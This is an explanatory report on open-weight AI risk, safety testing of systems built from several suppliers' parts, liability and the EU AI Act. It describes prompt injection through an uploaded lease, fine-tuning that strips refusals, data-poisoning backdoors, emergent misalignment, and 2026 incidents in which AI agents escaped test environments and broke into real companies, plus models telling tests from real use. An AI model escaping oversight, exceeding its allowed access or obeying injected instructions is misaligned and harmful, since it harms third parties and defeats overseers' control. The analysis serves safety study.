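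In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because of the model's hacking ability (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques still got past those safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a commercial interest in this comparison, but Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the hacking tasks Irregular gave it.

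### The case for open weights

AISI warns about the risks of open weights but also relies on them for some of its research. Some safety experiments require researchers to look inside a model or change it, which an API doesn't allow. With open weights, anyone can run these experiments and check other people's work without asking the developer for permission.

Users also benefit from open models. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. It can adapt the model to its needs, and the developer can't later change or withdraw the hospital's copy. The same permanence makes open weights dangerous when an attacker has them, and it would be hard to give it to hospitals without also giving it to attackers.

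Closed models can also become unavailable when people need them. In June 2026, users lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including the US National Security Agency, which had been testing them, according to Slashdot's *China's AI Matches Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Causing Worry Over US Restrictions*. A company that already had the weights of a good model could have kept working. Niels Provos, who used to lead security teams at Google and Stripe, said the US restrictions were pushing companies worldwide towards cheap Chinese open-weight models.

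Defenders use open models during attacks, too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to help defend itself. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) points out that a US ban on Chinese models would have deprived an American company of that tool while an American model was attacking it.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped this attack could stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI calls that overstated, because attackers such as ransomware groups can change their methods in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Both may be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work within hours, and few hospitals have such staff.

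Open weights also reduce dependence on a few developers, because any hosting company can compete to run the model. They reduce dependence on a few chipmakers much less, since those companies mostly need the same chips.

### Harm beyond what existing tools allow

Supporters of openness often object that critics look at everything a model can do, when much of it was possible before. *Marginal risk* is the harm that a release makes possible beyond the harm people can already do with existing tools, such as search engines, ordinary hacking software and public models.

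*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes how to assess the additional risk from open models. An analyst picks a specific threat, works out how much harm it already causes and how well current defences handle it, then looks for evidence that open models make it worse. The analyst also considers how hard it would be to defend against the additional harm.

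OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it published its gpt-oss models in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. The resulting model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models.

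How much GLM-5.3 added to what attackers could already do depends heavily on which existing tools are counted. On one of Anthropic's internal tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 percent of 100 tasks, and GLM-5.2 never did, so GLM-5.3 added something new compared with models anyone could already download. It added very little compared with Mythos Preview, but most criminals couldn't use Mythos Preview. The comparison with downloadable models therefore seems fairer for judging what ordinary attackers gained.

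Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that smaller open models can match frontier models if they have a better *harness*, the software that coordinates a model's work. It cites the Czech company Aisle, which used a smaller, cheaper model to reproduce Mythos's discoveries of vulnerabilities. If that is generally true, publishing a stronger model adds less risk than its test scores suggest. But Aisle's result covers only finding vulnerabilities, and an attacker also has to write an exploit. Building a sophisticated harness also takes skill, so a model that works without one could still help less skilled attackers.

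Releasing a model sometimes makes an existing kind of attack cheaper. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and skilled attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch had GLM-5.3 study the fixes for six Firefox releases, and it produced working exploits for about $1,000 each. The marginal risk comes from the lower price and the larger number of people who could carry out the attack.

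The test can also miss risk that builds up when many developers apply it one after another. Suppose each of ten releases raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the previous one. Every developer can truthfully say that its model added almost nothing, but together they have raised the chance by ten points. A regulator could avoid this by comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date instead of with the latest model, but it would then blame the tenth developer for harm that the first nine had already made possible.

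### Safeguards that survive modification

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI warns that people with the weights can often undo this training easily. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers made a version of GLM-5.3 that refused less but could still do most of its normal work.

Another approach is to put a filter around the model. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A business can use it to protect its customers from harmful answers, but it won't stop an attacker, who can run the main model without it.

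A more durable method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated tasks. When they tried to teach the models the missing material, the models resisted training on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of it, over ten times more than earlier safeguards had withstood. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a question or let them search for it.

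Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data is probably much harder for hacking than for pathogens. A developer can leave out specialised papers on pathogens and still have a good general model, but hacking relies on the same skills as ordinary programming. Developers also have to choose what to filter before training, so filtering can't fix a model that people have already downloaded.

AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees safety, though combining several could reduce the risk. All of them depend on developers choosing to use them. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, and the White House's voluntary programme for reviewing frontier models reportedly doesn't cover open ones.

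## Testing the safety of systems assembled from separately supplied parts

Most published safety tests examine models, but a business that uses AI usually buys a product made up of a model and other parts, often from different companies. The company that combines these parts into a working system is called the *integrator*.

Suppose an integrator builds an assistant that helps housing charities answer tenants' questions. The assistant uses a large developer's base model, which a legal-software company has *fine-tuned*, or trained further, on thousands of housing letters. When a tenant asks a question, the assistant searches a database of leases and case files and gives the model the question and the relevant pages. It can send emails through an outside tool, and a filter from a security company checks those emails for other people's personal details.

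| Part | What its supplier tests | What its supplier assumes |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | General ability, and refusal of harmful requests | Later training will leave the refusals intact |
| **Fine-tune** | Quality of the housing letters | The base model is still as safe as before |
| **Database** | Documents are complete and up to date | The model will treat documents as information, not as instructions |
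| **Email tool** | Messages reach the address given | Whoever calls the tool has permission to send |
| **Filter** | It catches names and addresses in plain text | All outgoing text passes through it as plain text |

The assistant can be unsafe even if all five suppliers pass their own tests. A landlord could upload a lease containing a line that tells the assistant to email him the tenant's file, an attack known as *prompt injection*. The database would store the lease correctly, and the tool would deliver the email to the address it received. The filter might let the email through because it looks for other people's details, and the file belongs to the tenant in the conversation. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) credits OpenAI and Anthropic with showing that prompt injection does more damage when a system both reads untrusted material and can act. Only the integrator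 has all five parts, so probably nobody else will test for this attack.

### How one part's guarantee depends on another

Engineers handle such dependencies with *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Each part has a contract, (A, G), where A is the set of conditions its surroundings must meet and G is the behaviour guaranteed if they do. Engineers can then analyse each part separately before checking that the contracts are compatible. *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) credits these contracts to Abadi and Lamport's 1995 work, among others.

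*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) uses the notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ for the claim that any system containing part M will have property P as long as assumption A holds. In the housing assistant, let P be "no email reveals another tenant's details" and A be "all outgoing text is in the body of the email". The argument for safety then has two premises and a conclusion:

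⟨A⟩ Filter ⟨P⟩

⟨true⟩ Model ⟨A⟩

therefore ⟨true⟩ Model and filter together ⟨P⟩

The conclusion requires both the filter supplier's promise and the premise that the model always puts its text in the body of the email, whatever the other parts do.

Suppose the assistant sends 10,000 emails a month, and 200 of them would reveal another tenant's details if not blocked. The filter catches 99 percent of these, so two get out. Then the base model's developer releases an update that handles long documents better, and the assistant starts putting half its letters in attachments, which the filter can't open. Of the 200 dangerous emails, 100 now go out unchecked and the filter misses one of the other 100, so the assistant leaks details 101 times a month instead of twice.

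The filter still scores 99 percent on its supplier's tests, and the developer's tests show an improvement. The developer never promised to keep text out of attachments, and may not know that the filter exists. The update made the second premise false, and no supplier had written that premise down.

Even when suppliers write everything down, their contracts can be circular. The model's developer may accept a few bad answers because it expects customers to use a filter, while the filter's supplier may have tuned its product for a model that rarely gives bad answers. The two-premise rule doesn't allow each part to rely on the other. More elaborate rules do, but they require extra proof that this mutual reliance doesn't let both parts fail at once.

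Contracts for AI models are also harder to write than contracts for ordinary software. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) noted that researchers had no agreed formal definition of a correct neural network. The approach in *ScenicProver* (2025) suits AI better because it calculates the probability that a system satisfies a contract, but small probabilities of failure add up. If a system relies on five assumptions and each holds in 99 percent of cases, at least one could fail in as many as 5 percent of cases.

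### How many combinations there are to test

The integrator could test the whole assembled system instead of relying on contracts. A fixed product has one configuration to test, but if each of the five slots has four interchangeable suppliers, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 configurations.

Faults often involve only two or three parts, so testers can find many of them by testing a small fraction of the possible configurations. *Combinatorial interaction testing* chooses configurations so that every pair of parts, or every group of three, appears together at least once. A system with five slots and four suppliers for each has 1,024 possible configurations. There are 10 ways to choose two slots and 16 pairs of suppliers for each choice, which makes 160 pairs to test. One configuration covers 10 pairs, and 16 well-chosen configurations can cover all 160.

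Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the usual turnaround for the security evaluations it runs for AI developers at 48 to 72 hours, which gives a rough idea of how long testing takes.

| Coverage | Configurations | Time, testing one after another |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed product | 1 | 2–3 days |
| Every pair of parts | 16 | 32–48 days |
| Every group of three parts | 64 | 128–192 days |
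| Every configuration | 1,024 | 5.6–8.4 years |

Testers can work on several configurations in parallel, but they would have to keep retesting, because an update to one supplier's part changes 256 of the 1,024 configurations.

An integrator that picks one supplier for each part and stays with it has only one configuration to test. The number of configurations is large for products that switch between suppliers automatically, and for a supplier that wants to know whether its part is safe in every customer's system. An integrated company also has to retest its product after each update, but it knows when the updates are coming.

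### Safe parts that are unsafe together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two AI agents can together reach a forbidden result that neither could reach alone. The proof needs only three capabilities, two of which together produce the third. For example, if one agent can read private files and another can contact the outside world, but neither can do both, together they can leak the files. The paper describes the example as deliberately minimal. It proves that approving agents separately can't guarantee a safe system, but it doesn't estimate how often real systems fail.

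*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that a list of approved parts cannot always permit every safe combination without also permitting unsafe ones. If model 1 is safe with tool 2 and model 2 is safe with tool 1, a list that permits both combinations must include all four parts. It then also permits model 1 with tool 1, which may be unsafe. A regulator could avoid this by approving combinations instead of parts, but would again face the problem of how many combinations there are.

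*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) looked for potentially harmful combinations of "skills", add-ons that give an agent new abilities. An automatic scanner checked 211,575 pairs in which each skill was safe by itself, and flagged 47,075 (22 percent) for having a forbidden combination of abilities, such as reading files and sending data out. But people audited 200 of the warnings and judged only about 18 percent valid, after weighting for how common each type was. That suggests very roughly 4 percent of all the pairs could do harm, though an agent that has both skills may never use them that way.

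An attacker can also combine models on purpose. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested whether a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that rarely refuses could together do what neither could do alone. For one task, writing a working program with a deliberate security weakness, they used 100 programming problems with three possible weaknesses each and had GPT-4 judge the results.

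Claude 3 Opus, the capable model, never succeeded alone because it refused. Llama 2 70B, the weaker one, succeeded 2 percent of the time, or 3.3 percent when it worked in steps. When Opus did the harmless part of the work and Llama did the rest, the pair succeeded 43 percent of the time. Every request Opus received was harmless, so its safeguards hadn't failed. The gain varied a lot between pairs. Another weak model, Mixtral, succeeded 25 percent of the time alone and 31 percent with Opus.

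These models are now old, and the experiment doesn't show how much combining today's models would add. The result still matters for modular systems because a model's developer usually can't see which other models its customers use.

The connections between parts can fail too. *AgentRFC* (2026) examines the protocols that link agents to tools and to one another, and argues that two protocols can be secure separately but insecure when a third piece of software bridges them. In one pattern, a customer's agent connects to a server that passes requests to a second server without disclosing it. Because the agent trusts the first server, it accepts whatever the second one sends back, and it cannot check where the material came from.

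### Faults that arrive with a part

Fine-tuning can remove safety behaviour that the base model's developer tested. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, was enough to undo its refusals. Training on ordinary, harmless instructions also made it comply with more harmful requests, though the effect was smaller. A company that fine-tunes a model on housing letters could therefore weaken the model's safeguards without meaning to.

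Later work found that fine-tuning can change a model's behavior well outside the subject of the training. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave malicious or otherwise disturbing answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. A supplier that tested only the code the model wrote would have missed the change.

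Models can pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They trained a second copy of the same base model on those lists. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. In another version, training had made the first model malicious. The researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the second model still gave malicious answers to nearly 10 percent of the test questions.

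"Subliminal Learning" showed that a model trained on number sequences generated by another model can pick up that model's traits, even though an inspector reading the training data would see only numbers. The effect mostly vanished when the two models had different base models, which limits the danger from buying another developer's data. It is more worrying for the many companies that fine-tune the same base model and train on each other's outputs.

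Some suppliers, or people who break into their systems, introduce faults deliberately. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included documents with a hidden trigger. About 250 of these documents were enough to make the models produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, and the larger models needed no more than the smaller ones. The experiment doesn't show that more harmful behaviour would be as easy to plant.

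In September 2025 the security company Koi reported malicious code in postmark-mcp, a package already in circulation that let AI agents send email. Its first 15 versions worked normally, but the next secretly sent a copy of every email to the package's developer. An integrator that had carefully tested an earlier version and then accepted updates automatically would have installed the malicious one.

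### Inventories, pinned versions, system tests and safety cases

The simplest way for integrators to manage these problems is to keep an inventory. A *software bill of materials* lists every component in a product and its version, and newer formats also list models and training datasets. When a component turns out to be faulty, the integrator can look up which of its products contain it.

An inventory is only as complete as the information that suppliers provide. Hopkins and colleagues observe that companies in AI supply chains often disclose little about what they depend on. They add that a model's output carries no reliable mark of its source, so it may be impossible to prove afterwards that one model learned from another. An inventory could therefore list a fine-tuned model correctly but omit the model from which it picked up an unwanted trait. A list of parts also doesn't show how they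 behave together.

Integrators can also *pin* a version, which means they keep using a specific release until they choose to change it. This would have protected the housing assistant from the update that put letters in attachments, and users of postmark-mcp from the malicious release. But pinning also delays security fixes, and integrators can't postpone updates forever because developers eventually retire old models.

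A pinned model's behavior can also change because the developer still controls the machines that run it. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025, and even customers that had pinned a version could have been affected.

The third method is to test the assembled system, which can reveal interactions that component tests miss. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses lessons from industrial accidents to argue that this is still not enough. Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the danger comes from how components and people interact. If a charity worker starts approving the assistant's emails without reading them, the system has changed, but no test of the software would detect the change. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in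 the *International AI Safety Report*, add that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous behaviour may not appear during testing.

A *safety case* brings this evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the housing assistant, it would contain the claim that emails don't reveal other tenants' details, the filter's test results, and the assumption that all text is in the body of the email. When the model changes, the integrator can see which claims depend on it.

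The hard part of a safety argument is dealing with its assumptions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that provably stays within its budget, where the proof doesn't show that the seller charged no extra fees. The paper asks which assumptions the parties accept, who takes responsibility for them, and what happens if they fail. A base model's developer can't answer these questions for a product it has never seen, and the integrator may lack the evidence about the model needed to answer them.

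According to *Pandora's Toolbox*, a single monitor that could read everything every part receives would reduce the problem of several agents to the problem of one. But the paper notes that the agents may belong to different companies with their own safety systems. An integrated company could build such a monitor without asking other companies' permission.

### Reusable parts in cars and aircraft

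Carmakers also assemble products from other companies' parts. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, a supplier can develop a part, such as a control chip for brakes, before it knows which car will use it. The standard calls this a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down its assumptions about the car, and the carmaker has to check each one. If an assumption is false, they have to analyse the effect and change the part, the car or the safety argument.

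American aviation authorities have a similar system for reusable software. Their 2004 guidance lets an aircraft project reuse evidence that they accepted on an earlier one. The software's developer has to disclose its limitations and known faults and provide installation instructions. The company seeking approval for the aircraft still has to show that the software is safe in that aircraft, because the authorities approve the aircraft or engine, not the software by itself.

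A component's good record in one system does not show that it will be safe in another. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost less than a minute after lift-off in 1996. Its navigation software had worked well on Ariane 4, but it relied on horizontal speed staying below a limit that the new rocket exceeded. The backup computer ran the same software and failed for the same reason.

AI integrators could adopt the rule that suppliers state their assumptions and integrators check them. Following this rule would have exposed the problem with attachments, but only if the filter's supplier had known that its assumption was worth stating.

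Other parts of aviation practice would be harder to copy. Aircraft components exchange data in fixed formats, and many airliner computers keep programs in separate areas of memory so that one can't corrupt another. The parts of an AI system exchange ordinary language, so a document passed between them can contain instructions. Aircraft software also changes rarely, and a significant change requires new evidence of safety. Applying that rule to AI would greatly slow product improvements, which may be acceptable for a medical system but excessive for a shopping assistant.

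### The case for separate parts

*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer et al., 2025) argues that building AI from separate parts can make it safer. In its proposal, "expert orchestration", independent "judge" models rate many other models on qualities such as accuracy and legality. A router then sends each request to a suitable specialist. For a complicated task, one model might make a plan, a supervisor model would review it, and others would carry out the steps.

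Advocates of combining specialist models claim several advantages over using a single general model. A narrow model is easier to test because testers have fewer kinds of input to cover and clearer right answers. Improving one specialist model doesn't damage the others, whereas retraining a general model to fix one fault can create another. The points where one model hands work to the next are natural places to monitor, but a user of a single general model sees only the final answer. The operator can also replace a model it no longer trusts.

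The paper supports its claims about cost and quality with routing experiments, but none show that orchestrated systems cause less harm. Six of its ten authors worked at Martian, which sells model routing. The paper acknowledges that a few companies could come to control the orchestration itself.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each spot a dangerous plan 90 percent of the time, and the system stops when at least two object. If their mistakes are independent, the system catches 97.2 percent of dangerous plans (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). If all three always make the same mistakes, it catches 90 percent, no more than a single judge would. Quirke and colleagues accept that many specialists will derive from the same general models, and *Subliminal Learning* gives a reason to think that these specialists could share hidden faults.

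Dividing a task can also hide its purpose. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the capable model received only harmless steps. A supervisor that reviews the complete plan could detect the purpose, but the system has to give it that plan.

### What the 2026 test incidents show

Some of the systems that failed in 2026 were ones that developers use to test models. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests run with Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular and reports that neither company knew about the faulty setting.

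This closely resembles the housing assistant's failure. Anthropic wrote its instructions to the model for a sealed environment, which Irregular's machines did not provide. Anthropic admits that neither company checked the internet connections carefully enough beforehand or monitored the tests as they ran. Both could also have reviewed the records more thoroughly afterwards.

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six. Checking whether the machines could reach the internet would have been far easier than searching for the consequences. The July review was also incomplete. A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August, and Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for a later assessment, according to The Next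 Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Irregular also tested models for OpenAI, Meta and Google, and all three had similar incidents. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the four companies' apparent loss of control over their models was largely one supplier's mistake, and therefore a failure to manage a supplier. Google's case shows that owning most of the stack doesn't protect a company from a fault in a service it buys.

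The separation between the companies slowed public disclosure. Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July, but Google confirmed its incidents only in September. Google had decided they didn't warrant disclosure because they caused no harm, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Irregular also traces the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes three incidents in three scenarios.

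But separation also helped people find the fault. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed a different incident, and Anthropic's findings led to checks that covered Irregular's other customers. If each developer had built its own tests in private, one company's discovery might not have reached the others. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions and agree on them with the customer. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has introduced its own checks that test environments are sealed and a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape before they take effect.

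The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, prompting Anthropic's review, had escaped from a test that OpenAI ran itself. Information failed to reach the people who needed it even though no outside evaluator had misunderstood OpenAI's instructions.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about related activity, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which cites OpenAI's technical report. When agents' activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI opened a security investigation, repaired the affected system and resumed testing. The leaders of that response didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its importance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face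 incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI also ran the tests with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents. This gives limited support to the view that an integrated company can overlook its own faults until an outsider notices. Hugging Face was the victim, not an inspector, and in Anthropic's case the two victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. OpenAI also hadn't built its entire test system itself. The agents exploited a service that was another company's software, running on OpenAI's machines.

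OpenAI had an advantage over Anthropic and Irregular because it owned the models and the records and also ran the test environment. Once it understood the problem, it could stop the tests and investigate without negotiating access. It could also decide how much outsiders would examine. It commissioned a review from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to cover only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warning in May and the decision in June to let the test continue.

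## Who is responsible when harm passes through several companies

When many people contribute to a harmful result, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible, because each did only part of the work and perhaps none could have foreseen the outcome. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in a 1980 article about government officials. Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, applied it to software and listed three other barriers to accountability: people accept bugs as a fact of life, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she co-wrote, argues that society is just as vulnerable and has more at stake now that much software learns from data.

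In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) extend the problem to separate companies linked by flows of data. They describe an "accountability horizon", the point in the chain beyond which a company can't see. A hospital, for example, knows who sold it a program but may not know whose model the program uses.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the final user may never hear about a risk. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential, it may not know that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when two suppliers' products interact. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. These criteria can point to different companies, for example when one company made the faulty part but only another could notice the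 fault.

An integrated company also divides its work among many people, as OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face break-in showed. But an injured person can sue the company without finding out which of its teams made the mistake.

### An update that misleads a sepsis predictor

Hopkins and colleagues work through a hypothetical case in a hospital. Doctors dictate their notes, and a transcription model turns the speech into text, which goes into an electronic record. A second model, from another company, reads the record and estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

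The transcription company then releases an update that works better overall but is worse at a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. Suppose the error rate falls from 5 to 3 percent for 95 percent of doctors and rises from 5 to 15 percent for the rest. The average falls to 3.6 percent, so the company's tests show an improvement. But in some hospitals the sepsis model now receives faulty records and underestimates some patients' risk. Doctors respond too slowly to these patients, and several hospitals don't renew their contracts with the sepsis company, which may not know that the transcription company exists.

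Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to such a harm: stopping it, repairing the cause, compensating the people affected, and preventing it from happening again. They compare these responses in three kinds of market. In the first, one company supplies the records system and both models, and competes with other companies that do the same. In the second, which they call horizontal integration, one company supplies both models and an independent company supplies the records system. In the third, many small companies compete to supply each part.

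| | One company supplies everything | One company supplies both models | Separate companies compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | Hospital can't easily drop one feature or change supplier | Hospital may have to give up both models to be rid of one | Hospital can change its sepsis model, but the new one may read the same faulty records |
| **Repair** | Easiest, because the supplier controls every part | Records company can spot the change and ask for a repair | Hard if the companies don't know about one another |
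| **Compensate** | Supplier has little reason to admit fault and can blame the hospital | Supplier has little reason to offer much if hospitals lack alternatives | Fairly simple if someone can trace the cause, and refunds are likely |
| **Prevent** | Supplier can test and release updates in stages, but sets its own priorities | Companies have to coordinate, though the records company can monitor both sides | Companies have reason to agree on shared standards, but must cooperate to do so |

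The integrated company can repair the fault most easily, but it has little reason to admit it. It would also choose repairs that suit its business. The harm affects a minority of doctors in some hospitals, so the company might give it a low priority unless results worsened for many patients or a regulator took an interest.

A company that controlled both the speech and diagnosis models would have the authority to fix a fault but might not be able to find it. Hopkins and colleagues point out that errors become harder to locate when models are tightly connected, especially if the company replaces the two with a single model.

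Some of the integrated company's reluctance to pay compensation comes from weak competition, not integration. It can refuse because hospitals find it expensive to switch suppliers. If eight integrated companies competed and hospitals could move their records in a week, a supplier that denied an obvious fault would probably lose customers. A monopolist that sold only transcription could be just as reluctant to pay.

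The case is a thought experiment, so it can't show how often any of this happens. Cen and colleagues note that research on responsibility in AI supply chains has been mostly conceptual, and that there is relatively little data on which companies depend on which. The limits that OpenAI set on the outside review of the Hugging Face break-in fit part of the pattern.

### Why sharing a loss can weaken care

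Suppose the transcription company could have tested its update on recordings of doctors with many accents. The tests would have cost $6 million and reduced the expected harm by $10 million, so they were worth doing.

A company that bears the whole loss runs the tests, because it spends $6 million to save $10 million. If the transcription company and the sepsis company each bear half the loss, the tests save the transcription company only $5 million, so it doesn't run them. Together, the two companies are then $4 million worse off than if it had.

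The two companies can fix this with a contract. If the sepsis company contributes $2 million, the transcription company pays $4 million to save $5 million, and the sepsis company pays $2 million to save $5 million. Any contribution between $1 million and $5 million leaves both better off. But they have to know about each other first, and negotiating must cost less than the $4 million they would gain together.

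Companies can also agree on an *indemnity*, a promise by one company to cover another's losses from a particular cause. An indemnity encourages care only if the loss falls on the company that can prevent it. If the transcription company promises to cover the sepsis company's losses, it bears the full $10 million, so it runs the tests. If the sepsis company makes the promise instead, the transcription company saves nothing by testing.

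Bargaining power may matter more than the ability to prevent harm in determining which company agrees to cover the loss. Hopkins and colleagues observe that model developers can use non-negotiable terms that disclaim responsibility, and that customers with few alternatives have to accept them. This results from concentration among model developers, and it can leave the loss with a company that has no access to the model.

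Even a single company responsible for the whole loss may skip the tests. If it has a 50 percent chance of paying, because patients often can't prove what went wrong, the tests save it $5 million on average. The transcription company would save the same amount if it split the loss with the sepsis company. An integrated company that avoids paying for half its faults therefore has no more reason to be careful than two separate companies that always pay their shares.

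Insolvency has a similar effect. Suppose the $10 million comes from cutting the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 2 to 1 percent. A company with assets of $400 million can't lose more than $400 million, so the tests save it only $4 million.

| Arrangement | Saving to the company that can test | Cost to it | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It bears the whole loss | $10 million | $6 million | Yes |
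| It bears half the loss | $5 million | $6 million | No |
| It bears half, and the other company contributes $2 million | $5 million | $4 million | Yes |
| It indemnifies the other company | $10 million | $6 million | Yes |
| The other company indemnifies it | $0 | $6 million | No |
| It bears the whole loss, but pays only half the time | $5 million | $6 million | No |
| It bears the whole loss, but has assets for only 40 percent of it | $4 million | $6 million | No |

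Courts can restore the incentive without a contract if they make a careless company pay the entire loss. The transcription company would then owe the full $10 million whenever it skipped tests that were clearly worth their cost. But the court would need to know that the tests were possible and what they would have found, and the transcription company has most of that information.

Structure affects who can get such evidence. An integrated supplier would have the audio, the transcripts, the update history and the sepsis scores, so it could work out the cause quickly and keep the answer to itself. Separate companies would each have only some of the records, but if patients sued both, each would have a reason to produce whatever showed the other was at fault.

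### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A *provider* develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system in its work. In the hospital case, the sepsis company is a provider and the hospital is a deployer.

The sepsis model would almost certainly count as *high-risk*, the category for AI systems that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. Its provider would have to manage risks, test accuracy and ensure the system keeps logs. The hospital would have to follow the instructions, monitor how the system performs and report dangers to the provider. It would also have to make sure the input data it controls, which could include the faulty transcripts, is suitable.

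Under Article 25, another company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, a hospital that uses a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients to treat first would become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it never changed the model.

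The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system. It still has to give the new provider the necessary information, technical access and help, unless it has clearly said that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore free a chatbot's developer from having to help the hospital.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its component suppliers that specify the information and technical access the provider will receive. This rule would have helped with the unwritten assumptions in the housing assistant. It may not cover the hospital case, because the transcription company sells to the hospital and has no contract with the sepsis company. The high-risk duties had not begun to apply by early December 2026.

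The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A developer must give companies that build products on its model enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do. The Act calls these companies "downstream providers", and an integrated company that builds on its own model counts as one too, but it has no separate customer to complain about missing documents. Developers of freely licensed open-weight models are exempt from the documentation duty unless their model is classed as posing systemic risk, which brings extra obligations.

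A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold for the compute used in the modification at a third of the compute used to train the original model. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. If the company can't find out how much compute the original training used, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

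For DeepSeek-V3.2, the threshold would be about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The 750 chips in the export-rule example would take about two months to reach it. Fine-tuning a model on housing letters would take far fewer operations.

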